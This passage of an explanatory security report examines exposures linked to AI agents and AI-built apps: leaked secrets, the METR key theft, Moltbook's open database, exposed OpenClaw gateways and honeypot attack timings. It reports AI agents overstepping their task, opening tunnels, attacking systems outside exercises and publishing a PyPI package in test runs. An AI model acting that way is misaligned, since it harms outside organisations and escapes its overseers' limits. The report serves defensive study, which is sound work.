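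The workaround also spread. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the approach as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Markovic mentions no outsiders using the images other than the researchers who found them. Most were screenshots, which can embarrass a company or reveal a customer's data but don't let anyone log in.

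Credentials can also leak through the commands that coding assistants save. An assistant can save commands that a user has approved so that it doesn't have to ask again, and those commands may contain passwords. A security professional writing for ironPeak describes adding Claude Code's settings file to a repository and noticing only afterwards that it held database passwords and access keys. Both the tool, which saved the secrets, and the person, who committed the file, contributed to the leak. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro counted 1,122 secrets in such files.

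The password leak that Udinmwen reported in November adds little to this because there seems to be no public first-hand account of it. It is therefore unclear who could see the passwords and whether anyone tried them.

### The closest thing to a complete case

Attackers stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal Amazon cloud server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The server was open to the internet behind a Google login. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the app on it, describing the app to an AI and letting the AI write the code. The app held the key, which gave access to METR's account with an AI company.

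The app had a fail-open flaw, so when its login check broke, it let everyone in and gave no warning. It stayed open for several days. METR suspects the attacker found it by searching certificate logs for new sites whose names contained words associated with language models and agents. The attacker got an agent on the server to reveal the key and installed an SSH key to get back in later.

Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to run AI models on METR's account, using credits worth about $600,000 at market prices. The AI company had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill. METR also runs large evaluations, and in a security update quoted by The Stack, it wrote that it was used to "getting lots of weird rate limit and API errors", which made the theft harder to spot.

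This case includes an exposure, its discovery and its use against a named victim. But the exposure came from a flaw in AI-written software and from a person's decision to put that software online with a valuable key inside. The published accounts don't describe an agent opening the server to the internet or disabling the login as a side effect of another task. The open database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, belongs in the same category.

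In a second exposure at METR, a public website for viewing transcripts of AI tests accidentally let visitors query the database behind it, and a bug could have given them unpublished data. Attackers who were targeting METR probed that part of the site but apparently never found the bug. An independent researcher found and reported it, and METR paid them a reward.

| Exposure | Did the task need it? | How long it stood | Who noticed | Known use by others |
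|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's tunnel | No | Unknown | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the developers | None, but the far end is unknown |
| OpenAI's public load balancers | No | Probably about a day | OpenAI's responders | None |
| Key material in OpenAI's cache | No | Perhaps six days | OpenAI's responders | Agents running on another OpenAI model |
| Claude's package on PyPI | Possibly, within the exercise | About an hour | PyPI's security systems | 15 scanners ran it |
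| Screenshots on GitHub | The images, but not public access | Until at least September 2026 in some cases | Glow Labs | None |
| METR's app | An AI wrote it and a person deployed it | Several days, then three weeks of key use | METR | An attacker used about $600,000 of credits |

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an outsider breaking into a system through a side effect of an agent's actions. The session Elastic traced is not an example either.

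This absence of reported break-ins is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because an investigator who finds an open port after a break-in usually can't tell whether a person or an agent opened it. ROME's developers traced the activity to their agent by matching firewall alerts with detailed training logs, and Elastic had a record of which program had started each command. A small company that has let an agent set up its server is unlikely to have either kind of record, and would probably attribute the break-in to an ordinary misconfiguration. Companies also have little reason to report such an incident publicly, or to mention the agent if they do.

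Most side effects of agents' work probably never lead to a break-in. A tunnel may close before anyone learns its address, and a public screenshot may contain nothing an attacker can use. The published cases can't show how many of the exposures with no reported attack were harmless and how many led to break-ins that nobody traced back to an agent.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Most reports of these incidents omit the number of sessions without one, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Glow Labs counted images that had already leaked, and nobody knows how many other agents shared screenshots privately. ROME's developers analysed logs from their entire dataset, but their account of the incident only sorts the problems into categories, without giving the frequency of each.

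Anthropic's July review comes nearest, because it started from a known number of test runs. Of the 141,006 runs, six ended with a model gaining unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004%, or about one run in 23,500

These were break-ins during hacking exercises, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that a coding agent leaves a tunnel open. Only one of the six runs produced the PyPI package. The review also missed a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. But a web server left running on a developer's laptop would not have been severe enough to count, and many of those transcripts came from settings with no internet connection.

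Figures from deliberately difficult tests are much higher. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI exercise in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The setup around the model matters at least as much as the model itself. In preliminary experiments after its own incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. A rate measured for one model in one setup could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more for a different model and setup.

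To measure how often agents leave tunnels and keys behind, researchers would have to check a random sample of ordinary agent sessions, listing each machine's open ports, running tunnels, valid keys and domain records before the session and again a week later.

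## Surveys of secrets and services exposed by AI-built software and agent gateways

Large surveys of public code and the internet cover far more than incident reports, but they give totals or rates per commit or per published app, not rates per agent task.

### Secrets in code written with an agent

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public changes on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (March 2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public commits made during 2025. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, and a secret is a password, access key or similar credential written directly into a file. The report gives a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code and 1.5% for all public commits.

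GitGuardian identifies Claude Code's commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author and gives an Anthropic email address. The line shows that the agent took part, but not who wrote which parts. A developer may have pasted the key into the file before asking the agent to commit it. If a developer deletes the line, the commit looks like human work. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers still decide what to accept and publish.

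GitGuardian describes both percentages as shares of commits that contain a secret. The 1.5% looks more like the number of secrets per hundred commits:

28.65 million secrets ÷ 1.94 billion commits ≈ 1.48%

One commit can contain several secrets, so the share of commits with at least one is probably lower. The comparison should still hold, because Claude Code accounted for 0.4% of the commits and 0.9% of the leaks, also a ratio of about two.

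We can't tell from that ratio whether using Claude Code causes leaks, because nobody assigned developers to use it at random and the two groups surely differ. According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year, and beginners may both rely more on agents and know less about handling keys. The projects probably differ too. GitHub automatically blocks many commits that contain a key it recognises, but keys from newer AI companies often get through. Developers who use agents are plausibly more likely to build apps on those companies' models. If so, their mistakes would reach public GitHub more often than those of equally careless developers who use only older services.

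Commit size could explain most of the gap. From April 2025 onward, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as other commits. If every line is equally likely to contain a secret, doubling a commit's length would roughly double its chance of leaking one. The observed leak rate was about 2.1 times as high (3.2 ÷ 1.5). Under that assumption, the agent would leak no more per line than a person does.

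The gap also closed during the year. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian connects the fall with the release of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But it also reports that the lengths of human and AI-assisted commits had evened out by the end of the year, so it is hard to separate a more careful model from smaller commits. (Elsewhere in the same report, GitGuardian describes Claude Code's commits as still consistently larger.)

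These monthly figures don't fit the headline rate of 3.2%, because a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, and August's peak was 3.1%. Claude Code's commits also grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so December alone made up more than a quarter of the year's total. Even if every other month had matched August's peak, the average would have been only about 2.6%. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy. The safest reading is that Claude Code's commits leaked secrets more often for much of 2025, perhaps up to twice as often, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the year.

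Even an ordinary leak rate produces many leaks at this volume. At 13 per 1,000 commits, December's commits would have contained about 28,000 secrets. The models behind these figures are at least a year old, so the rate for today's agents could be much higher or lower.

### How many of the secrets work

A detected secret may be a made-up example, a key its owner has revoked, or a password for a test system that no longer exists. GitGuardian filters out obvious placeholders and, where it can, tests the remaining credentials on the services they belong to. It reports the results for one kind of file that is particularly important for agents.

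The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools such as search engines and databases. The user lists each connection in a configuration file, and many official setup guides show the access key written straight into that file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 worked when it found them:

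2,117 ÷ 24,008 ≈ 8.8%

Google keys made up 19% of the working secrets, the largest share, followed by PostgreSQL database logins at 14%. Most of these leaks probably come from people following a setup guide and then publishing the whole folder, so they are better evidence of how people set up agents than of what agents do. Such keys are widely used. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs these agents connect to, which found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, which lets a service issue limited access that expires.

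About one in ten secrets in GitGuardian's other collections also worked. It scanned code servers and software registries that companies had left open to the internet, and found that 12% of the 57,000 secrets on the code servers and 15% of the 23,000 in the registries worked. It also analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had stolen from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 (11%) of the 33,185 different secrets in that data still worked.

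These shares are minimums, partly because GitGuardian can test a secret only if it knows which service the secret belongs to and has written a check for that service. Its data includes 1.3 million secrets with no such check, and it rates about 17,000 of those as critical. A password for a database behind a company's firewall would also probably fail a test from outside, but it would still be useful to an attacker who had got inside. However, GitGuardian considers about 10% of valid secrets low-impact, for instance because they open only a test account.

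If one in ten of the secrets in Claude Code's commits worked, the 3.2% rate would mean roughly one working secret per 300 commits. This guess combines two different populations and is too high if the monthly figures are right.

Scanners also miss some leaks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and explains that ordinary detectors look for strings in source code. In a skill, a password can sit in the middle of a plain-English instruction, or a script can print it to the screen, where the model reads it and may repeat it. As more of an agent's setup is written in prose, counts based on source code will probably miss a growing share of the secrets.

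### Apps that anyone can open

Several companies now offer services that build an app from a description and put it online in the same step. In May 2026, the Israeli security company RedAccess reported 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. That is

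5,000 ÷ 380,000 ≈ 1.3%

Axios checked several of the apps itself. They exposed unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier, financial information from a Brazilian bank, and a health company's list of active clinical trials. RedAccess also found a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, as well as less sensitive material such as a couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium. Google had indexed many of the apps, so an outsider could find them through a search without scanning for them.

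On some of these platforms, an app was public unless its owner changed a setting. An employee who asked for an internal tool could therefore publish it by accepting the default. This exposure comes from the platform's default rather than the agent's work, but the result is much the same for the company whose data is in the app.

The 380,000 includes apps that were meant to be public, since many people build an app for others to see. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that public apps being reachable is expected behaviour, and Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. The 5,000 is more interesting but hard to check. Lovable and Base44 complained that RedAccess had not given them the addresses, and Axios doesn't describe how RedAccess decided what was sensitive. The 1.3% also leaves out private apps, so it doesn't measure how often a newly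 built app exposes something.

An app with a public address can be safe if it checks who is making each request, but many apps built by AI do this badly. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) analyses 1,186 vulnerabilities in such apps. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities, and affected 64% of the apps. Small projects averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities and the largest averaged 12.4, although the number per thousand lines of code fell from 0.85 to 0.22 as projects grew. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports missing login checks and passwords written into the code among its findings from seven early prototypes, which are too few to show how common these flaws are.

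Both studies examined code rather than deployment. To measure deployment choices, a researcher could give several agents the same task many times, such as putting a small app with a database online, and record the ports, permissions and access rules each one left in place. The work on infrastructure templates that Jha and colleagues cite comes closer to this. But security checks on templates often also cover matters such as encryption and logging, so a template can fail without exposing anything to outsiders. The high failure rate therefore doesn't measure how likely an agent is to expose a service.

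### How a harmless key opened Moltbook's database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how easily a normal design can become an open database. Its founder said publicly that he had written none of the code himself and had left it to AI. The site launched on 27 January 2026. Four days later, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed it like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way to read and change everything in its database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

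Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases and lets web pages query them directly. A traditional website puts its own server between the visitor and the database, and that server holds the password. With Supabase, the code running in the visitor's browser sends the query, so it needs a key, which anyone can read in the page's code. Supabase designed the key to be public. It identifies the project the request is for, and is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may see what.

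Those rules are called Row Level Security. The developer attaches them to each table, and the database applies them to every request. A rule might let users read only rows with their own user ID. A stranger who requests the whole table should then get an empty list or an error.

Moltbook didn't have these rules, so a key that is harmless in a properly configured project gave access to the whole database. Wiz took the key from the page's code and queried the table of agents for three names and their access tokens. The database returned the tokens, including those of the site's most popular agents.

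The researchers then found more tables by requesting one that didn't exist, because the error message included the names of ones that did. A second query system, GraphQL, listed the rest. In all, about 4.75 million records were open, including 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained what looked like working keys for OpenAI's services, so one missing setting at Moltbook also exposed accounts at an unrelated company. An outsider could have used the tokens to post as any agent on the site. The data also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents.

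Wiz contacted the maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the flaw 18 minutes later. The first fix, at 23:29, protected three tables. A second fix covered messages and votes, but at 00:31 Wiz found that it could still edit any post on the site, and changed one to prove it. The maintainer blocked editing at 00:44. Six minutes later Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses from people who had signed up for a future product. The last fix came at 01:00, a little under three hours after the report. Each table needed its own protection, so a developer who had fixed the first one could easily have thought the job was done.

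If the database had been open since the launch, the exposure lasted less than five days. At least one other person, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the open database in that time. Wiz doesn't describe anyone misusing it, but requests from a stranger copying the tables with the public key would have looked much like those from an ordinary visitor's browser.

This also makes leaked-key counts harder to interpret. GitGuardian reports finding over 248,600 leaked Supabase secrets in 2025, up 992% from the previous year, but doesn't say how many, if any, were publishable keys. Finding a publishable key in public code reveals almost nothing about the danger, which depends on rules inside the database that a scanner can't read.

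### Counting exposed OpenClaw gateways

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs continuously on its user's machine or rented server. It can read email, run commands and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp. Its gateway program receives the user's instructions and serves a control page, normally on port 18789. The software began as Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and took its present name a few days later. Its sudden popularity let scanning companies track a new kind of exposure as it appeared, and their counts of exposed instances range from about 20,000 to over 600,000.

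The search engine company Censys counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw instances on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". This search would have missed any gateway whose title already used the newest name, OpenClaw.

The security ratings company Bitsight had found only about 350 OpenClaw instances on 27 January, because its general scanner covers hundreds of ports and takes a long time to scan the whole internet. The company then built a probe just for port 18789 and ran it across the internet every day. By 8 February it had recorded more than 30,000 distinct instances, according to Bitsight researcher João Cruz in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. This total includes every instance seen at least once, so it is higher than the number online on any particular day.

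SecurityScorecard, a competitor of Bitsight, published its own numbers on 9 February. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) gives 28,663 internet addresses and a later total of over 40,000. The larger figure appears to count instances rather than show growth in addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, and one address can host more than one instance.

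The count of exposed OpenClaw agents soon rose to more than 135,000. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, notes that SecurityScorecard had published lower counts the same day. It is much more likely that the scan had reached more of the internet, or that the company had improved its method of recognising the software, than that nearly 100,000 people had exposed a gateway within hours.

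On 31 March, the security blog CyberDesserts searched Censys for hosts running OpenClaw on four ports and found 63,070, nearly all of them on port 18789. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) compares this with SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks. But Censys and SecurityScorecard scan separately and identify the software differently, so the difference may have little to do with what owners did. Censys's own count had nearly tripled since January, although the search had also changed.

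CyberDesserts explains more convincingly why scanners disagree. Some services send their own name when a scanner connects, and a search for that name alone finds few instances. Censys also checks web headers, certificates and other features of the response. According to CyberDesserts, counts from the two methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day, and a search of Shodan by name returns only a fraction of the Censys count.

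The largest figures are the least well documented. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances from checks in late March. Judging by a summary in Claw Times, that figure seems to come from a VentureBeat article involving the security company Cato Networks. A public "watchboard" lists exposed OpenClaw addresses, and *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, by AI Insight Log, put its total at 250,586. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, a post by fanweixiao that also promotes a commercial service for running agents securely, gives a total of 605,904, which appears to be later. The watchboard's entries include an activity state, which suggests that some of them may no longer be online, and if it keeps old entries, its total can only grow.

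Cruz traced a widely shared map, presented as showing exposed OpenClaw instances, and found that it showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

In a newer count, Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) gives the totals as 164,088 servers in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. An Axios article, *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026), covers the same data, and ClawBeat's summary of it (2026) gives over 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control pages, slightly below the March figure and far below the largest claims.

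| Counted by | When in 2026 | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with one of two older titles |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances seen at least once on port 18789 |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 28,663 | Internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214 | Instances at those addresses |
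| SecurityScorecard | By 12 February | Over 135,000 | Instances, after a jump within a day |
| CyberDesserts, using Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Responding hosts on four ports |
| Source unclear, repeated in *ASTELD* | Late March | Over 500,000 | Instances, method unclear |
| Public watchboard | Undated | 250,586, elsewhere 605,904 | Listed entries, possibly including old ones |
| Censys, via ClawBeat | Probably July | Over 54,000 | Control pages |

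The Censys figures are the best guide to the trend, because they all come from one company's scanner and two of the searches are public. They suggest that roughly 50,000 to 65,000 gateways were reachable at any one time between spring and summer. They don't show what share of OpenClaw gateways was exposed, because nobody knows how many people run the software. A falling count could therefore mean that owners became more careful or that they lost interest.

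Scans of this kind also miss gateways behind tunnels. Censys notes that many operators reportedly used Cloudflare's tunnels to reach their assistants, but that there are no authoritative figures on how many. Those gateways may have been better protected than the ones the scans counted, or their only protection may have been an address that was hard to guess.

Censys found 113,926 exposed servers running n8n, a tool for automating work between services such as Slack, Google Drive and AI models. That is more than for any other product in its report, including OpenClaw. Censys could read the version number on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those, or about 77,000, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. An n8n server stores the credentials for every service it connects to, so an outsider who breaks into one can get access to many other services. Censys adds that exposure alone doesn't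 prove that a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in.

### Whether OpenClaw listened publicly by default

SiliconANGLE and Constantinescu both report that OpenClaw accepted connections on all network interfaces by default, but Censys reported in January that it listened only on the local machine. If the first account were true of every installation, the exposed gateways would be mostly the fault of OpenClaw's developers.

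The project's documentation supports Censys's account of ordinary installations. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* gives loopback as the default on regular hosts. *docs: recommend loopback-only gateway bind*, a change to the project's security policy in place by March 2026, also names loopback as the default and tells users not to put the page on the internet.

OpenClaw's default is different in a container, which is an isolated environment for a program, with its own network. Docker is the most common tool for running containers. Inside a container, loopback refers to the container itself, so even the owner's browser on the same computer couldn't reach a gateway that listened only there. OpenClaw therefore listens on all interfaces when it detects a container and the user hasn't chosen a setting. The project's Docker setup script also uses a wide setting, called "lan", according to OpenClaw's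 *networking and storage*. The version of the script that OpenClaw distributed by March already did so.

A gateway that listens on all of its container's interfaces still can't be reached from the internet unless someone also publishes its port, which means telling Docker to forward traffic from the host machine into the container. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* says that the standalone image publishes no port. The setup script, however, relies on a published port, and Docker publishes ports on all of the host's addresses by default. On a rented server with a public address, this can expose the gateway to the internet.

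Traffic to a port published by Docker passes through Docker's own forwarding rules, so a rule in the host's ordinary firewall may not stop it. A user could block port 18789 with Ubuntu's standard firewall tool and still have it open to the internet. The documentation gives a separate set of rules to prevent this.

The claim that OpenClaw listened publicly by default is wrong for a normal installation and partly right for Docker. It is unclear how many of the exposed gateways ran in containers. *ASTELD* lists Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and deliberate choice among the causes of exposure but does not report how common each was.

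Cruz thinks many users chose to expose their assistant for convenience. They wanted to reach it from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server and picked the "LAN" option during setup. Their browser then could not connect fully because the page lacked encryption. Some users switched off the check with a setting called `allowInsecureAuth`, which the error message suggested for people who had to stay on an unencrypted connection.

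Others put a reverse proxy, a program that passes on web requests, in front of the gateway. Because the proxy ran on the same machine, the gateway treated a stranger's request as a local one. This could leave the assistant open without any login, even though the user had kept the gateway on loopback as recommended.

Most of the instances that Censys found in January still required a token, which is a password for the gateway, before a visitor could do anything. But owners could choose weak tokens, and Cruz found that the software accepted the single letter "a". Versions released before the final name change could also run with no authentication, and people kept installing them after the new version came out.

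Software flaws can make even a good token useless. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as vulnerable to attacks that let an outsider run commands. SiliconANGLE reports that 63% of deployments are exploitable, but 12,812 is only 45% of the 28,663 addresses and 32% of the 40,214 instances, so the 63% must be based on a different count. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, but this does not necessarily mean that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

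The defaults have become stricter since then. The current gateway will not start on any address beyond loopback unless the user has set up authentication, and it rejects blank tokens and the placeholder tokens from published examples. Its security check warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters. When a token or password is in use, the gateway also rejects requests that come through a proxy on the same machine unless the user has configured that proxy as trusted, which closes the gap that Cruz described. An outsider who finds one of the roughly 54,000 control pages in the latest count should therefore get less from it than in January, if its owner has installed the updates.

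## Honeypot experiments: how fast open services are attacked

Researchers use honeypots, decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, to measure how many exposed servers outsiders attack and how soon. A scan can count exposed servers but can't show either of these. Researchers put a honeypot online at a known time, record everything that reaches it, and note when someone first connects, first tries to get in and first succeeds.

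### What counts as an attack

The more realistic a honeypot is, the more it can record. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only the surface of a service, such as a login screen that rejects every password, so it can record guesses but never a break-in. A medium-interaction honeypot also responds to some commands. A high-interaction honeypot is a real system, so researchers can watch what an intruder does inside, but they have to stop the intruder from using it to attack others.

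Song, Smaragdakis and Griffioen (2025), in *Decoy Databases*, separated three kinds of behaviour. Scanning means detecting that a database is there, scouting means trying to log in or read data, and exploiting means manipulating the database or attacking the machine it runs on. They ran 278 decoy databases for 20 days in March and April 2024. The 58 more realistic ones received visits from 3,665 addresses, of which 324 went as far as exploiting:

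324 ÷ 3,665 ≈ 8.8%

Counting every visitor as an attacker would give about eleven times as many attackers. But the strict count can also mislead an owner, because these definitions class someone who copies a customer table and leaves as only a scout.

### Unit 42's 320 decoys

The best-known timings come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. For *Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds*, the team ran 320 decoys in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region in July and August 2021. The decoys were split evenly among four services: SSH, the Postgres database, Microsoft's remote desktop and Samba, which shares files over a network. The team gave some accounts weak passwords, such as "admin" for the user admin.

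Unit 42 counted any login with one of these passwords as a compromise, even if the intruder did nothing further. After each compromise, the team reset the decoy and put it back online.

Attackers got into 80% of the decoys within 24 hours and into all of them within a week. The average time to the first compromise varied widely:

| Service | Mean time to first compromise | In hours |
|---|---|---|
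| SSH | 184 minutes | About 3 |
| Postgres | 511 minutes | About 8.5 |
| Remote desktop | 667 minutes | About 11 |
| Samba | 2,485 minutes | About 41 |

The averages in the table are in hours, although some attackers needed only the "just a few minutes" that Unit 42 concluded it takes to find and compromise an exposed service. A few decoys that lasted a long time can raise an average considerably, so the typical SSH decoy may have been compromised sooner than the table suggests.

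One attacker compromised 96% of the 80 Postgres decoys within 30 seconds. This seems to be the time the attacker took to get through all of them, not the time since they went online. If 77 decoys had fallen within seconds of launch and the other three had lasted the full week, the average would have been at most

3 × 10,080 minutes ÷ 80 ≈ 378 minutes

which is well below the reported 511. The attacker probably had a list of Postgres servers ready and tried the same passwords on all of them at once.

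Attackers compromised the average SSH decoy 26 times a day, or about once every 55 minutes, although the first compromise took three hours. Later compromises may have come faster because the decoy's address was on target lists by then, or the attacks may simply have come in bursts. Unit 42 notes that intruders often remove rivals' malware, so the gap between two compromises is roughly how long one intruder has the machine to itself.

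Unit 42 found that blocking known scanner addresses did not significantly reduce attacks. The team blocked between 600 and 3,000 of these addresses on 48 decoys, updating the list daily. It saw 85% of the attacking addresses on only one day, and just 18% reached more than one decoy. Location affected the number of attacks only for SSH, where Asia-Pacific decoys received 50% more than North American ones.

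### Newer tests with databases

These timings are more than five years old. In more recent experiments, attackers still broke in within hours, though none of those experiments repeated Unit 42's design at the same scale.

van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues, in *All Your Database Are Belong to Us*, studied attackers who log in to a poorly protected database, delete its contents and demand a ransom. Their own decoys fell victim 14 hours after going online. According to the comparison of honeypot studies by Song and colleagues, these were five MySQL databases, which collected 131 ransom notes over 40 days in June and September 2024. Fourteen hours is longer than Unit 42's average for Postgres, but the two studies timed different things. Unit 42 stopped the clock at a successful login, while a ransom attack also has to delete the data and leave a note.

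Van Liebergen and colleagues also studied real victims, examining ransom notes from 60,427 compromised database servers over three years. About 6,000 of these servers were newly infected in March 2024, up 60% from a year earlier. The researchers attribute 76% of the infected servers to a single group. At least for databases, then, the attacks seen on decoys also happen to real servers.

In 2026, the security company Varonis put a MySQL database with a public address on each of three cloud services. Varonis' *MyBait* reports that password-guessing began within eight minutes. The database on Google's cloud had the root password "password", and an attacker got in within hours, after about 576 failed guesses. The attacker listed the tables, copied some data, deleted the tables and left a note demanding 0.0094 bitcoin. The attacker claimed to have a full backup, but the query that Varonis published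 fetches only ten rows from a table, so paying would probably have recovered little. Varonis restored the database, and a second attacker broke in six hours later.

Nobody got into the databases on Amazon and Microsoft Azure. Azure doesn't allow "root" as an administrator's name, which may have stopped attackers who were guessing the password for that account. One decoy per cloud company is too few to tell which company is safer, but the result shows that an exposed database with a weak password sometimes isn't broken into.

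Attack counts are a weaker measure of the danger than these timings, because a program that guesses passwords can make thousands of attempts without ever getting in. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) describes decoys at the University of Dhaka that recorded an attack about every 16 seconds, from a total of 4,262 IP addresses.

### What intruders did with open container tools

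Some exposed services have no password to guess. Docker has a control interface that programs use to start containers, and a user who opens it to the internet without protection lets anyone start them. For *Container Orchestration Honeypot* (2023), Spahn, Hanke and colleagues set up 25 virtual machines running Docker and related tools at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each machine was a real system with one tool exposed on its usual port or ports. The decoys went online on 21 March 2022, and the first attackers arrived within minutes.

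Over 94 days, the researchers recorded 191 attacks, 142 of them on Docker. In a typical case, the attacker asked Docker to start a small, widely used container with the host machine's entire disk attached. A script inside the container then set the host's task scheduler to download and run the attacker's program every minute. The program usually mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides its users' identities. Some intruders also deleted rival miners, hid their own processes or used the machine to look for more victims.

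The total of 191 attacks is too low to use as an attack rate, because the researchers began blocking attacks they had already seen repeatedly. Comparing the decoys is more useful. Two machines running Docker on its unencrypted port, 2375, received 138 attacks in total, while two running the same software on the encrypted port, 2376, received four. Attackers had evidently built their tools for port 2375 and seldom tried 2376.

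Attackers also missed some valuable targets. Spahn and colleagues placed a working database login on a page that Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, shows to anyone when it is misconfigured. Nobody requested that page or used the login. Yet when the researchers scanned real servers, they found 52,631 settings in Kubernetes' public replies that might contain credentials.

Attackers used scripts against Docker, but in some attacks on Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs, they typed the commands by hand. One of these attackers explored the network, discovered that the machine was sending its records to a logging server and left. Several others also seem to have recognised the decoy.

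A more recent type of attack could make compromised machines harder to count. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found malware that infects a machine and then blocks others from reaching its Docker interface, so the exposure would look fixed in a scan.

### Decoy gateways for agents

Attackers have since adapted to agent software. In January 2026, researchers at Pillar Security set up a decoy OpenClaw gateway on port 18789. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that the first probes arrived within minutes and that some visitors were using the gateway's own protocol within hours.

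In one session, the visitor connected like a normal client, checked that the gateway was working, and requested lists of its agents and conversations. It then requested the configuration, which on a real gateway contained keys for AI companies and messaging apps in plain text. Other visitors requested an old version of the protocol, probably to find gateways without the 26 January security fixes.

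Not all of the attacks would have worked. Fogel and Cohen write that every method the attackers tried exists in the software, but in their own analysis they found that the gateway has no method matching the messages meant to run commands. The attackers had apparently adapted these messages from an attack on a tool for Google's Gemini and added OpenClaw's file names.

The traffic came from only seven addresses, one of which sent 67% of it. Fogel and Cohen don't say how many requests the decoy received or how long it ran. It was online during the sudden growth that Censys recorded in late January, when interest in these gateways was probably unusually high. The experiment shows that some outsiders learned the protocol very quickly, but not how long an ordinary gateway would stay safe today.

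Searches for the files of AI tools started a little later. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reports 52 requests for such files between 10 March and 13 April 2026. They reached the sensor of a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects logs from sensors run by volunteers. The requested files included `/.openclaw/secrets.json` and `/.claude/.credentials.json`, where the tools may keep keys. All the requests came from a single address, which had been scanning the sensor for other things since January.

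Fifty-two requests in five weeks is very few compared with the attacks on databases. But *At The Edge Clear* (2026) reports that GreyNoise's sensors also recorded attackers mapping coding assistants' credentials between 2 and 9 March, so this address was probably not the only target. These requests would be dangerous for a developer whose agent had started `python -m http.server` in the wrong folder. In the home folder, the server would expose Claude Code's credentials file if there was one. In a project folder, it could expose `/.claude/settings.json`, which was also on the list.

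### Attacks on model and tool servers

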